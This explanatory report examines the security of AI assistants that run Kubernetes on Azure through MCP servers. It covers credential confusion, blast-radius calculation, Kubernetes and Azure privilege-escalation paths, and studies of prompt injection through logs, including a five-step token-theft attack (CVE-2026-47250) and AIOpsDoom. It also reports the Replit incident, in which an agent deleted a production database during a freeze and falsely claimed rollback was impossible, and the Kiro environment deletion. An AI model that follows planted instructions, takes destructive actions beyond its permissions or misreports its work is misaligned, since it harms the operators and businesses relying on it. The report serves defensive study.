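Azure MCP Server is more cautious, in that an administrator has to set a variable before it will use workload identity or a managed identity, according to Glama's *Authentication and Security for Azure MCP Server*. But selecting a credential doesn't always work there either. Lim (2025), in *Azure MCP Server*, reported that the program ignored a variable meant to select a managed identity and tried to open a browser login, which failed on a server. An administrator notices a failed login but may not notice Dana's leftover variables, because the login they produce works.

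### kubectl may use a different identity

The five methods cover the Azure login used by `az`. `call_kubectl` uses the credentials in the kubeconfig, which may belong to a different identity. If AKS-MCP runs in a pod without a kubeconfig, kubectl normally uses the pod's Kubernetes service account. So the same assistant can act as a managed identity when it resizes a node pool and as a service account when it deletes a Deployment.

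On AKS clusters that use Entra ID for sign-in, kubectl normally gets its token through a helper program called kubelogin, whose mode determines whether kubectl and `az` use the same identity. In the `azurecli` mode, kubelogin uses the existing `az` login and doesn't cache its own token, according to Microsoft. If leftover variables have switched `az` to the pipeline's identity, kubectl then reaches the API server as the pipeline too. In the device-code mode, Dana signs in to kubelogin separately by entering a code in her browser, and kubelogin keeps its own token. `az` could then be running as the pipeline while kubectl still runs as Dana with her cluster-admin rights. kubelogin can also use a managed identity or workload identity. In its managed identity mode, it uses the machine's default identity if nobody specifies one, according to Microsoft.

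A kubeconfig can bypass Entra ID. AKS clusters have a local admin account unless someone disables it, and a person with the right Azure permission can download a kubeconfig containing a certificate for that account. The API server accepts the certificate without contacting Entra ID, so a copy would still work after Dana's Entra account was blocked. The certificate makes its user a member of a Kubernetes group that can do anything regardless of RBAC, and it can remain valid for up to two years. Cluster logs show the same generic username for everyone who uses it. On clusters that don't use Entra ID for sign-in, the ordinary kubeconfig also contains an administrator's certificate.

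This matters if Dana once downloaded the admin kubeconfig for an emergency and left it selected, because `call_kubectl` would use it regardless of the restrictions on her Azure account. AKS-MCP blocks the Azure command that downloads a kubeconfig, but not the use of one already on the laptop. Lampwick could disable local accounts, and should then replace the cluster's certificates so that old copies of the kubeconfig stop working.

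Amazon and Google offer close equivalents. An AWS access key and a Google service account key file resemble a client secret, and by default neither expires. For pods, Amazon has IAM roles for service accounts and EKS Pod Identity, and Google has Workload Identity Federation for GKE. Virtual machines on both clouds can get temporary credentials from a metadata service, and people can log in with `aws` or `gcloud`. The AWS command-line program gives kubectl a token that lasts about 15 minutes, while Google's plugin normally supplies one that lasts about an hour. The precedence trap applies here too, because the AWS command-line program and Google's client libraries check environment variables before a person's saved login.

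### A flaw that could expose a managed identity's token

In March 2026 Microsoft disclosed CVE-2026-26118, a server-side request forgery flaw in Azure MCP Server. This kind of flaw lets an attacker make a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. AKS-MCP is not on the list of affected products.

The flaw could expose a managed identity token, according to Microsoft's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26118* (2026). Some tools expected the identifier of an Azure resource but accepted a web address instead. The server then sent that address a request that could include its managed identity token. The attacker had to be able to interact with an assistant that used the server, but didn't need administrative access. With the token, the attacker could use the managed identity's permissions, but gained no wider rights in the company's directory.

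Microsoft rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and fixed it in versions 1.0.2 and 2.0.0-beta.17. It credited its employee Daniel Santos with the discovery and knew of no attacks at the time. MITRE's public record, *Azure MCP Server Tools Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), includes an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which also listed no exploitation. Cisco Talos (2026) describes the token in nearly the same words, so it adds little independent confirmation.

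The advisory doesn't make fully clear what an attacker could reach with a stolen token. Entra ID normally issues an access token for one service, such as storage or Azure Resource Manager, and Microsoft doesn't specify which tokens the server could have sent. But Microsoft does say the attacker could potentially reach any resource open to the identity, and without more detail a company should plan for that.

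Azure kept the managed identity's certificate safe, but the attacker didn't need it because the server leaked a token obtained with it. A managed identity avoids the risk of leaving a secret in a file, but the server can still send its token to the wrong address.

### Most MCP servers use simpler credentials

AKS-MCP seems to have more login options than most MCP servers. Skverer (2025) examined open-source MCP servers of all kinds in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, a study for Astrix, which sells credential-management products. About 88% of the servers needed credentials. About 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, which typically work for a long time and are rarely replaced, while 8.5% used OAuth. Among servers that used API keys, 79% got them from environment variables.

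These figures are approximate. Skverer collected 5,205 code repositories, but about 30% didn't contain a real MCP server, which leaves roughly 3,600. A language model classified them from their README files without examining the code, and it couldn't identify the credential type for 26.4% of servers. The collection also favoured popular projects.

The study is also an imperfect guide to Kubernetes assistants. Neither a kubeconfig nor an `az` login fits the categories Skverer gave the model, so the model may have labeled many Kubernetes servers as unknown. The study supports the modest conclusion that long-lived keys in environment variables are common among MCP servers. A developer who has set up a few of these servers may well give AKS-MCP a client secret out of habit.

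### The roles determine what the assistant may do

Replacing that secret would make theft harder, but it wouldn't restrict the assistant. If Lampwick gave a service principal, a managed identity and Dana the Contributor role for its subscription, Azure would let any of them delete the cluster. With only the Reader role, none of them could. According to the azure-api-mcp developers, an agent with the Reader role can only read, however the program is configured.

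The login method affects how easily someone can steal the credential, how long a stolen copy works and who gets blamed for actions taken with it. It affects permissions only by determining which identity is used, as when the leftover variables replaced Dana's restricted account with the pipeline's. If Lampwick moved the pipeline from a client secret to a managed identity and kept its Contributor role, an assistant that logged in with the new identity could still delete the cluster.

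## How far can the damage spread?

An assistant's blast radius is everything it can read, change or destroy, either directly or through identities it can take over. Its roles list what it can do at the start, but some of those permissions also let it take over other identities with their own roles. An assistant that can only start pods in one namespace may therefore be two steps away from deleting every cluster the company has.

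To work out a blast radius, Dana would start with the actions the assistant's roles permit. She would add every identity those actions let the assistant obtain, counting a stronger version of itself if it can change its own roles. Then she would look at what the enlarged group can do, and repeat the process until a round adds nothing new. Mathematicians call the result a closure. If P(S) is the set of actions open to a group of identities S, and O(A) is the set of identities that someone can obtain by performing the actions A, the calculation is:

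```
S(0)   = {the assistant's identity}
S(n+1) = S(n) ∪ O(P(S(n)))
```

The calculation stops when S(n+1) equals S(n), and the blast radius is P of that final group. The formula pools the group's actions because some steps require two identities, such as one that can read a database password and another that can reach the database over the network.

A closure shows what damage is possible but not how likely it is. An assistant that misreads a log will probably cause damage using only the rights it starts with. An attacker who controls the assistant has a reason to work through the later rounds, and a model that looks for a way around a refusal could take some of the same steps.

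### The same role can reach ten Secrets or a thousand

Lampwick's single cluster is too small to show the differences, so suppose the company has grown to four clusters in one Azure subscription, each with 25 namespaces and 10 Secrets per namespace. That makes 250 Secrets per cluster and 1,000 in total. Secrets are a crude measure of damage, because the payment provider's key matters more than most of the others, but they are easy to count.

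Suppose an assistant has the built-in `edit` role in the `checkout` namespace of one cluster. It can read 10 Secrets and start pods as any service account in that namespace. If those service accounts have no rights elsewhere, the second round adds nothing and the total stays at 10. If someone has installed a deployment tool in `checkout` whose service account is a cluster-admin, the assistant can start a pod as that account, and the total rises to 250. If the tool's pod can also log in to Azure as a managed identity with the Contributor role for the subscription, a further round adds the other three clusters, and the total reaches all 1,000 Secrets.

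An assistant with cluster-admin rights on one cluster has access to 250 Secrets and every service account in that cluster. Whether it can reach anything outside the cluster depends on what the cluster's pods can do in Azure and whether any Secret contains a login for another cluster.

The third identity, a Contributor on the subscription, starts with no Kubernetes permissions. If the four clusters' local admin accounts are enabled, it can download an administrator's kubeconfig for each cluster and then read all 1,000 Secrets. Disabling the local accounts only adds a step, because a Contributor can re-enable them in the cluster's settings.

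| Starting identity | Secrets it can read at once | Blast radius if no pod it can control has wider rights | Blast radius if one such pod has Contributor on the subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor of one namespace | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| cluster-admin of one cluster | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Contributor on the subscription | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The figures for the editor assume that the cluster stops pods from taking over the machines they run on. Many clusters don't.

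### Permissions that lead to more permissions

Permission to read Secrets can give access to other identities. Microsoft leaves Secrets out of its read-only role for AKS because they can contain service account credentials, which someone with the role could use to call the API as those accounts. Recent versions of Kubernetes no longer create such a Secret automatically for each service account, but old ones may remain and administrators can still make new ones. A Secret may also hold a cloud key or another cluster's kubeconfig. Permission to list Secrets is enough to read them, since the list can include their values.

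Permission to create pods can also give access to a namespace's credentials, because RBAC controls who may create a pod but not what they put in it (Learnk8s, 2023). The creator can choose any service account in the namespace, and Kubernetes normally gives the pod that account's token. The pod can also load any Secret in the namespace, which is why Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* treats creating a workload as indirect access to Secrets. Permission to create a Deployment or a scheduled job has the same effect, since Kubernetes then creates the pods. Lampwick would gain little by forbidding the assistant to read Secrets in `checkout` while still letting it deploy software there.

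An identity with the `pods/exec` permission can run commands inside a running container. The container's service account token is normally stored in a file there, and its passwords are often in environment variables. An identity with permission to create `serviceaccounts/token` does not need to enter a pod. It can request a new service account token from the API server and use it from any computer that can reach the server.

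The `impersonate` permission lets an identity send a request in someone else's name. The API server checks that the sender may impersonate that person, group or service account, and then applies the other identity's permissions to the request. The assistant could act as Dana without her password or token if Lampwick allowed it to impersonate any user.

The Kubernetes API server normally stops anyone from creating a role with permissions they lack, or from attaching such a role to an account. The `escalate` permission removes the first restriction, and `bind` removes the second. An assistant that can create role bindings and has `bind` on all roles can make itself a cluster-admin in one request.

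Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* lists `escalate` and `bind` among the common escalation risks, along with creating PersistentVolumes and certificate signing requests. A PersistentVolume is storage that pods can use, and it can point to a directory on a node's disk. If the cluster approves a certificate signing request, the requester gets a certificate that could identify them as somebody else.

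Access to a node's disk matters because the node holds the tokens of all the pods running on it, as well as the kubelet's own credential. *"WireServing" Up Credentials* (McClendon, McNamara and Paullus, 2024) shows that an attacker who could run commands in one ordinary pod on certain AKS clusters could retrieve the node's setup data, which contained a token for registering machines with the cluster. The attacker could then use that token to get a certificate in an existing node's name. Kubernetes lets a node read the Secrets used by its own pods, so an attacker who got a certificate for every node could read all the Secrets in use.

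Microsoft has fixed that route from pod to node. But a node still has to read its pods' Secrets to run the pods, so anyone who takes over a node by another route gets those Secrets too. Kubernetes lets people create privileged pods, which have extensive access to the node, unless an administrator restricts this. In a cluster without that restriction, Lampwick's `checkout` editor could start a privileged pod on each node, and the number of Secrets it can reach could rise from 10 to nearly 250. For similar reasons, Kubernetes advises against running powerful pods on the same node as publicly exposed ones.

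### A "read" permission that runs commands

In January 2026, the security researcher Graham Helton published a way to run commands in other people's pods using `get` on `nodes/proxy`, a permission that appears to allow only reading. Administrators often give this permission to monitoring programs, which use it to collect metrics and logs from the kubelet on each node.

The kubelet has its own interface, separate from the API server, that can report on containers and run commands in them. It uses a request's HTTP method to decide which permission to check. An ordinary request to run a command uses POST, which requires `create`. But a client can also send the same command over a WebSocket, a two-way connection that begins with a GET request. In that case, the kubelet checks only for `get` before running the command.

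According to *When “Read-Only” Isn’t* (Limanowski and Brown, 2026), an attacker needs a credential with this permission and a network route to the kubelet. Limanowski and Brown work for Horizon3.ai, which sells a test for the problem. A pod inside the cluster often has a route to the kubelet, while Dana's laptop often doesn't. An attacker with both the credential and the route can run commands in any pod on the nodes within reach, including privileged system pods, and may go on to take over the cluster.

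Helton found 69 Helm charts, the packages used to install software on Kubernetes, that use `nodes/proxy` permissions. Some request the permission only if the user turns on a particular feature, so not all 69 are exposed by default. The list includes Inspektor Gadget, a monitoring tool that AKS-MCP can deploy, so an assistant could add an identity with this permission to the cluster while helping Dana diagnose a network fault.

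The official chart for the Rook-Ceph storage system granted even more access. It included a service account with both `get` on `nodes/proxy` and permission to read every Secret in the cluster, according to zwindler (2026) in *nodes/proxy GET*. Anyone who could start a pod as that account could read all the Secrets and also run commands.

Helton reported the problem to the Kubernetes security team in November 2025. The team replied in January that the behaviour was intended and would not get a CVE, a number in the public catalogue of security flaws. It agreed that `nodes/proxy` was risky, but said a fix would need a second permission check in both the kubelet and the API server, an approach it considered brittle and possibly incomplete. It preferred to give monitoring programs narrower permissions so they would no longer need `nodes/proxy`.

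Helton objected that Kubernetes 1.35 had fixed the same mistake for `pods/exec` by adding a second check. He also showed that permission to run a command depended on the type of connection, since an ordinary POST request for the same command failed with the same credential. His technical case is strong, because a permission system that separates reading from writing should apply the same rule to a command over any connection. The security team's doubts about a second check explain why it chose not to repair the old permission, but they don't show that the existing check is correct.

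The narrower permissions became generally available in Kubernetes 1.36 in April 2026 (Kubernetes, 2026). They help only if software makers and administrators switch to them, because existing `nodes/proxy` grants still work. Under Kubernetes' *KEP-2862*, the kubelet first checks for a narrow permission and then falls back to `nodes/proxy`. Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization* now warns that `get` on `nodes/proxy` is not read-only and lets its holder run commands in any container on the node. When Dana calculates a blast radius, she has to count `get` on `nodes/proxy` as permission to run commands.

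### From Azure into the cluster

Several Azure roles grant access to a cluster, and two of them have similar names. According to Microsoft, Azure Kubernetes Service Cluster Admin Role exists only to let its holder download the local administrator's kubeconfig. Azure Kubernetes Service RBAC Cluster Admin allows every action on every resource in clusters that use Azure RBAC for Kubernetes permissions. An assistant with either role can gain full control of the cluster, using the downloaded kubeconfig in the first case and its own login in the second.

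A single role assignment can give an assistant access to several clusters if its scope is broad. If Lampwick used Azure RBAC for its clusters and assigned the second role for the whole subscription, that assignment would cover all four clusters and any that the company created there later. With the corresponding Reader role, the assistant could read most objects in all four clusters, but not Secrets.

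Besides downloading a kubeconfig, someone with Azure's Contributor role can use AKS's run-command feature, which starts a temporary pod in the cluster and runs kubectl there. On clusters that don't use Entra ID for sign-in, these commands run with administrator rights. A Contributor can also use Azure's management interface to run a script on the virtual machines that serve as nodes. Blocking public access to the API server doesn't prevent either, because the requests go through Azure Resource Manager.

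An assistant with the Contributor role can't assign Azure roles to itself or anyone else, but it can attach an existing managed identity to a virtual machine and run software there as that identity. If one of Lampwick's managed identities is an Owner of the subscription, the assistant can use that identity to assign any role.

As of June 2026, users who followed Microsoft's instructions for running AKS-MCP inside a cluster created a managed identity with the Reader role for the entire subscription. In a comment in the command, Microsoft told users to choose Contributor instead if they wanted write access. The command accepts a narrower scope, but someone who copies it as written grants the role on every resource in the subscription, even if the assistant only needs to work on one cluster.

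The Reader role on a whole subscription is much less dangerous than Contributor. An assistant with Reader can see the configuration of clusters, networks and databases, which would help an attacker plan, but it can't change them or download an administrator's kubeconfig. The last row of the table shows how far the damage could spread if the assistant has Contributor.

In the same example, anyone who can create pods in the namespace `aks-mcp` can also use the managed identity, because Azure accepts tokens from the service account `aks-mcp` in that namespace. If the company chose the Contributor role, an editor of this one namespace could log in to Azure, download kubeconfigs for all four clusters and read 1,000 Secrets. The AKS-MCP maintainers no longer support running the server in a cluster, but an old installation keeps its identity and roles until somebody removes them.

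### From the cluster into Azure

Workload identity lets pods access Azure resources outside the cluster. Lampwick's checkout pods, for example, might use it to read invoices from a storage account. An assistant that can run commands in those pods can read the invoices too, even if its own Azure login has no access to them. How much it can access this way depends on the roles that each team gave its application, perhaps years before anyone installed an assistant.

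Nodes also have Azure identities, which pods can often use through the metadata service. An AKS node's identity usually has limited rights, such as the right to download container images, but teams sometimes add more because that is the easiest way to get an application working.

The cluster also has its own identity, which AKS uses to manage storage and networks. Microsoft says the identity's permissions include deleting disks, snapshots and load balancers. A cluster administrator can make use of this identity without its credential, by sending requests only to the Kubernetes API server. For example, if the assistant deletes a storage claim, AKS may delete the Azure disk behind it.

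Attackers have already moved from pods into cloud accounts. In December 2025 they began exploiting React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used web framework, to run code inside application containers. *Kubernetes attack surface explodes* (van Klinken, 2026), a summary of findings by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, reports that the intruders stole service account tokens and took cloud credentials from environment variables, then moved into the underlying cloud accounts. They also stole database passwords and, in several cases, installed cryptocurrency miners. An assistant with `pods/exec` would start from the same position inside the container without needing a flaw in the website.

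### The Azure Backup dispute

A role can also give access to a cluster through another Azure service. In March 2026 the researcher Justin O'Leary reported such a path to Microsoft, through Azure Backup for AKS. This service needs broad access to copy and restore a cluster's contents, so a feature called Trusted Access gives it cluster-admin rights.

*Microsoft Silently Patched a CVSS 9.9 Privilege Escalation in Azure Backup* (O'Leary, 2026) describes an attacker who starts with the Backup Contributor role on a backup vault and no Kubernetes permissions. When the attacker turns on backup for a cluster, Azure automatically sets up Trusted Access. The attacker can then get the cluster's Secrets from a backup or restore a malicious workload into the cluster. O'Leary calls this a confused deputy problem because the backup service uses its own broad rights on behalf of someone who lacks them.

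Microsoft rejected the report on April 13, saying the attacker already had administrator access to the cluster. O'Leary denies this and says the attacker gains that access through the attack. He took the matter to the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and companies handle reports of flaws. The center validated the problem on April 16 but closed the case on May 6, after Microsoft advised against assigning a CVE number. Under the CVE system's rules, Microsoft has the final say on numbers for its own products.

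O'Leary tested the path again in May and found that it no longer worked. Users now had to set up Trusted Access themselves before turning on backup, and the service checked for permissions it hadn't required in March. He concluded that Microsoft had fixed the flaw without telling customers. Microsoft denied this to the news site BleepingComputer. Sharma (2026) reported in *Microsoft rejects critical Azure vulnerability report, no CVE issued* that a spokesperson called it "expected behavior that requires pre-existing administrative privileges" and said the company had made no product changes in response.

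The evidence supports O'Leary's claim that the path existed, because an outside body confirmed it. The evidence for the alleged fix is weaker. The new errors suggest the service changed between his tests, but they can't show why, and most of the public evidence comes from O'Leary himself. The two sides may also mean different things by "administrative privileges", since a person can have extensive rights in Azure and none in Kubernetes.

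In Lampwick's case, the name Backup Contributor doesn't suggest access to Secrets, so an administrator who searched only for Kubernetes roles would have missed the role. There is also no CVE or advisory, so companies that assigned it before May have no official record of whether they were exposed, or for how long.

### An intrusion that followed these steps

Unit 42 investigated a mid-2025 theft from a cryptocurrency exchange that followed much the same pattern as the calculation for Lampwick. It linked the attack to Slow Pisces, a North Korean state-sponsored group also known as Lazarus. People carried out this intrusion, and van Klinken's account doesn't mention an AI assistant.

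The attackers used a targeted phishing message to get into the computer of a developer who was logged in to the company's cloud with privileged access. They used that session to start a pod in the production cluster. The pod exposed the token of a service account that the company's software deployment system used and that had extensive administrative rights. This token let the attackers contact the API server directly, read Secrets and tamper with workloads in several namespaces. They left a backdoor in a production pod, moved on to the exchange's financial systems and stole millions in cryptocurrency.

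Each stage gave the attackers an identity that could do more than the last. They used the developer's session to create a pod, the pod gave them the deployment system's account, and that account gave them access to the rest of the cluster. The existing permissions allowed every step, so the attackers didn't need a flaw in Kubernetes.

This account of a single case comes from Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that detect such attacks. Unit 42 also reported signs of possible service account token theft in 22% of cloud environments in 2025, though these signs don't confirm that tokens were stolen. The case does show that attackers can find and use such a chain in a real company. It matters for assistants because AKS-MCP, by default, runs under the same kind of existing login that the attackers found on the developer's computer.

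### Some damage can't be undone

The risk an identity poses depends on what it can do to the resources it reaches, as well as how many it can reach. Suppose one assistant can only delete pods, but can do so in all 100 of Lampwick's namespaces. It could interrupt the whole business, but Deployments would replace most of the pods within minutes. A second assistant that can only read one Secret in `checkout` could expose the payment provider's key without interrupting anything.

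A company can usually reverse changes to Deployments if it has kept a copy of the right configuration. Dana can scale checkout back up from zero, or recreate a deleted Deployment from a file. Kubernetes doesn't keep deleted Deployments, so without the file she would have to rebuild it from memory. In either case, Lampwick can't recover the sales it lost in the meantime.

Deleting stored data is more serious. Each Kubernetes volume has a reclaim policy that determines what happens to the underlying disk when someone deletes the claim on it. With `Retain`, the disk remains and Dana can reconnect it. With `Delete`, which AKS's standard storage classes use, Azure removes the disk, and she needs a snapshot or a backup to recover the data. Deleting a namespace also deletes every storage claim in it, so under `Delete`, one command can remove several disks.

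Backups help only if the assistant can't delete them too. A Contributor on the subscription can delete its snapshots as easily as its disks, although some Azure backup settings delay or prevent permanent deletion. Lampwick would be safer with copies in a separate subscription that the assistant's identity can't access.

Nobody can undo the disclosure of a Secret. Dana can replace the database password, which stops further use of the old one, but she can't retrieve customer records that someone has already copied. If the Secret is an encryption key, replacing it doesn't protect old files that a thief already has. An assistant also adds places where the value can leak, because its tool output goes to the model's provider and may remain in the editor's chat history. Even if the assistant read the Secret by mistake, without an attack, Dana would have to replace the password and find every program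 that uses it.

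## What makes an assistant issue a harmful command?

An assistant can issue a harmful command because an attacker planted instructions in text it reads, or because the model made a mistake on its own. The API server handles both cases the same way, but the cause matters when choosing precautions, because a filter that detects hidden instructions won't prevent the model's own mistakes.

### Many people can write what the assistant reads

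When Dana asks why a pod keeps restarting, the model reads logs, events and the pod's description, and much of that text comes from other people.

| What the assistant reads | Who can put text there |
|---|---|
| Container logs | The program's developers, and often its users, because error messages tend to repeat the input that caused them |
| Pod descriptions | Whoever deployed the pod, through its annotations (free-text notes attached to an object), and the program itself, through the message it can leave when it stops |
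| Events | Mostly Kubernetes, but an event can repeat text the pod's author chose, such as an image name |
| Image metadata | Whoever published the container image |
| Tickets | Employees, and customers if a web form feeds the ticket system |
| Tool descriptions | The developers of each connected MCP server, who can change them in an update |

Researchers have shown that several of these routes work. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* summarises cases collected by the security vendor Noma Security. In one, called DockerDash, researchers hid instructions in the metadata of a Docker image. When Docker's assistant inspected the image, it ran commands of their choice on the developer's machine. In another, instructions reached Salesforce's assistant through a public web form. Someone also added instructions to Amazon's Q extension for VS Code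 through a malicious code contribution, telling the assistant to wipe the user's files and AWS resources.

Suppose Theo, who builds Lampwick's web pages, can deploy pods in `storefront` but has no rights in `checkout`, so he can't read the payment provider's key. He still controls what his program writes to its log. If Dana's assistant reads that log and follows an instruction in it, the command runs with her cluster-admin rights and can read the key. Theo has turned the assistant into a confused deputy, even though RBAC enforced every permission correctly. An intruder who took over one of Theo's programs could do the same.

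### A log line that could steal an operator's token

CVE-2026-47250, a flaw disclosed in June 2026 in the community server mcp-server-kubernetes, let someone in Theo's position steal the operator's credential. The server's `kubectl_generic` tool passed any option the model supplied to kubectl without checking it against a list of permitted options. Some kubectl options set which API server kubectl contacts and whether it checks that server's certificate.

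GitLab's *CVE-2026-47250* (2026) describes an attacker who can deploy pods but isn't a cluster administrator. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker's program writes one line of structured text to its log.
2. An operator with a privileged kubeconfig asks an assistant to read the log.
3. The model treats the line as an instruction and calls `kubectl_generic` with options that direct kubectl to the attacker's server and turn off the certificate check.
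4. kubectl sends its request there, including the header that contains the operator's token.
5. The attacker presents the token to the real API server and gets all of the operator's permissions in the cluster.

The redirected command doesn't need to change anything, because a request to list pods carries the same token as a request to delete them. If Dana's editor asked for approval, she would see a command that looks like a harmless read but contains an unfamiliar address. Her token would usually expire within 90 minutes, which is long enough to copy every Secret in the cluster. A kubeconfig with a long-lived service account token would give the attacker much more time.

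Investigators tested the flaw in two ways. They first confirmed the token theft end to end without a cluster, which is possible because kubectl sends the token to whatever address it is given. They then ran the full attack, with a line planted in real pod logs, on a kind cluster, a small test cluster that runs inside containers. The agent was Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic.

These tests show that the attack works, but not how often. GitLab's entry doesn't report a success rate, results for other models, tests on a managed service such as AKS, or attacks on real companies.

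OSV's *CVE-2026-47250* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source software flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 6.1 out of 10, the same as GitLab. The score assumes a high loss of confidentiality but no loss of integrity or availability, so it covers the theft of the token but not what the attacker could delete with it. A company whose operators are cluster-admins should therefore treat the flaw as more serious than its "medium" rating.

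Version 3.7.0 fixes the flaw, which affects all earlier versions. Version 3.9.0 fixed a later flaw that let attackers bypass the server's check for dangerous options, according to VulnCheck's *MCP Server Kubernetes < 3.9.0 Argument Injection via kubectl Structured Tools*.

### An attacker may need only the public website

Theo has an account on the cluster. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested attackers who had no account and no inside knowledge of the system. AIOps is the use of AI in IT operations. AIOps agents read telemetry, which consists of logs, metrics and traces (records of a request's path through the system).

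The attack tool AIOpsDoom first explores an application's public pages. It then sends requests designed to cause errors, placing the attacker's text where the application is likely to copy it into its telemetry. A burst of errors can also trigger the alert that starts the agent, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a real incident.

The planted text gives a false explanation for the errors and recommends a fix that would weaken the system. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking" because it gives the agent an easy but wrong answer to the problem it is already trying to solve. Ordinary prompt injections, which instead try to override the agent's task, never succeeded in the researchers' comparison.

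The experiment used three applications from AIOpsLab, a set of test environments for operations agents, along with two agent designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In each trial, the attacker tried to make the agent add a malicious software source, downgrade a program to a vulnerable version, or weaken a security setting. The researchers tried each of the 36 combinations five times, and the attack succeeded in 162 of 180 trials, or 90%.

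The success rate was 97% for a social network and 82% for a hotel booking system, where the attacker could insert text only into web addresses and the encoding garbled it. The rate also varied with the model, at 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1.

Another language model counted a trial as a success if the agent's proposed solution matched the attacker's. The 90% measures how often the attack persuaded the agents, and a human reviewer might have rejected some of their proposals. But the attacker designed the fixes to look routine, and the agents sometimes made them more convincing by adding accurate details about the system that the attacker didn't know.

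Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence called AIOpsShield. Before anyone deploys the agent, AIOpsShield sends a marker word through all the public inputs it can find and records which telemetry fields contain it. When the agent later reads telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as `User#12`. They report that the defence reliably blocked their attacks without making the agents worse at their work.

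At Lampwick, AIOpsShield could hide customers' delivery notes from the assistant. It would probably be less effective against Theo, because he controls the whole log line, and logs from a program he deployed after the tool was set up wouldn't match any of its templates.

### Newer models follow planted text less often

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models by late 2026, so the 90% rate is weak evidence about an assistant with a current one. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on cloud logs and similar records with 32 planted attacks, running each attack five times. The models had tools for running AWS and shell commands, but the test software intercepted the commands before they took effect.

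When the agents were free to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command exactly as written in 86.2% of trials. The rate was 52.5% for GPT-4o, 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Telling the agents to investigate without fixing anything reduced the rate to zero or near zero for most models, but Llama still ran the command in 30% of trials.

Shah also tried products meant to detect prompt injections. Microsoft's product flagged one of the 32 attacks and Google's flagged none, although both recognised the same text when it wasn't inside a log.

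Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but in 19.4% of trials it ran a different command that Shah classed as dangerous. It ran no dangerous commands on harmless logs, which suggests that the planted text still influenced it. Shah used text patterns to decide which commands were dangerous, so some of them may have been reasonable steps in an investigation. The study is also a preprint by a single author.

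Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on newer models in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents involving AI agents as 108 offline tests. Almost every test has a control version without the supposed cause, such as planted text or a shared database. Five models ran each version three times, and a program checked whether the reported harm had occurred. The harm occurred in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control runs.

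| Model | Harm with planted instructions | Harm with malicious or altered tools and packages | Harm with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 49% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 73% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 62% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 62% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 67% | 29% |

The first column suggests that current models follow planted instructions far less often than the agents in the telemetry study did, though two of the five still follow them in more than a fifth of runs. The models did much worse with tools that their own users had installed, which an agent has little reason to doubt. The second column shows that they caused harm in roughly half to three quarters of those runs.

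Neither study repeated the AIOpsDoom attack, so there is no newer figure to compare directly with the 90% rate. That rate is still a fair warning for companies using models of that generation, and the Llama results suggest that some open models are just as easy to mislead. Lampwick could expect a lower rate from a recent Claude or GPT model, but any specific number would be a guess.

### Assistants also make dangerous mistakes on their own

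Shah's test included ten harmless records as a control. Claude Opus 4.6 ran a command classed as dangerous in 9 of 50 trials on these records (18%), about the same as its 15.6% on records with planted attacks. Llama did so in 44% of trials on harmless records. Some of the harmless records described resolved incidents and the commands used to fix them, to test whether a model would run those commands again. At Lampwick, the assistant might find last month's note about restarting the database and restart it during today's sales.

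Wang and colleagues found that most reported cases of real harm were accidents. Of the 72 incidents in their catalogue that harmed someone outside a test or demonstration, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections. Data loss was the most common harm. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, and taking a drastic step without a confirmation or limit that a human process would have required.

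These counts probably understate attacks, since a company notices a missing database sooner than a copied password. They are also weak evidence about Kubernetes in particular, because only two of the 199 incidents the researchers considered suitable for replication involved cloud operations, while 67 involved coding agents. But several of the coding agents damaged production systems, including one that used an infrastructure tool to remove a company's entire production setup.

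### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to Tom's Hardware, he discovered on the ninth day that the agent had deleted a live database during what he called a "code and action freeze". The database held more than 1,200 records of executives. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission.

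He also accused the agent of covering up problems with invented data and false reports, according to NDTV. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told him a rollback couldn't restore the database, but he recovered the data manually. He thought the agent had either made up the answer or didn't know its recovery options.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, didn't dispute the deletion, which he called "unacceptable" and said should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Replit treated the deletion as a problem of access as well as of the model's behaviour, because an agent without a connection to the production database couldn't have deleted it.

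Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident to test that explanation. In their version, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search during a code freeze. The project's automated tests use the production database and recreate one of its tables, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair erases the live records. Current models erased the records in about half of the runs. When the tests used a temporary database, none of the 15 runs lost any data.

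The rebuild shows that a model can destroy a database while doing something that programmers consider good practice. The researchers didn't have Replit's logs, so they couldn't determine exactly what happened inside the company.

### The AWS disruption

A disruption affected part of AWS in December 2025, and the Financial Times later linked it to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon disputes much of the newspaper's account.

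According to The Standard, the newspaper reported that a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro make changes. The tool had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported at least two AWS outages involving the company's own AI tools. It cited four unnamed people, one of whom called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", as quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

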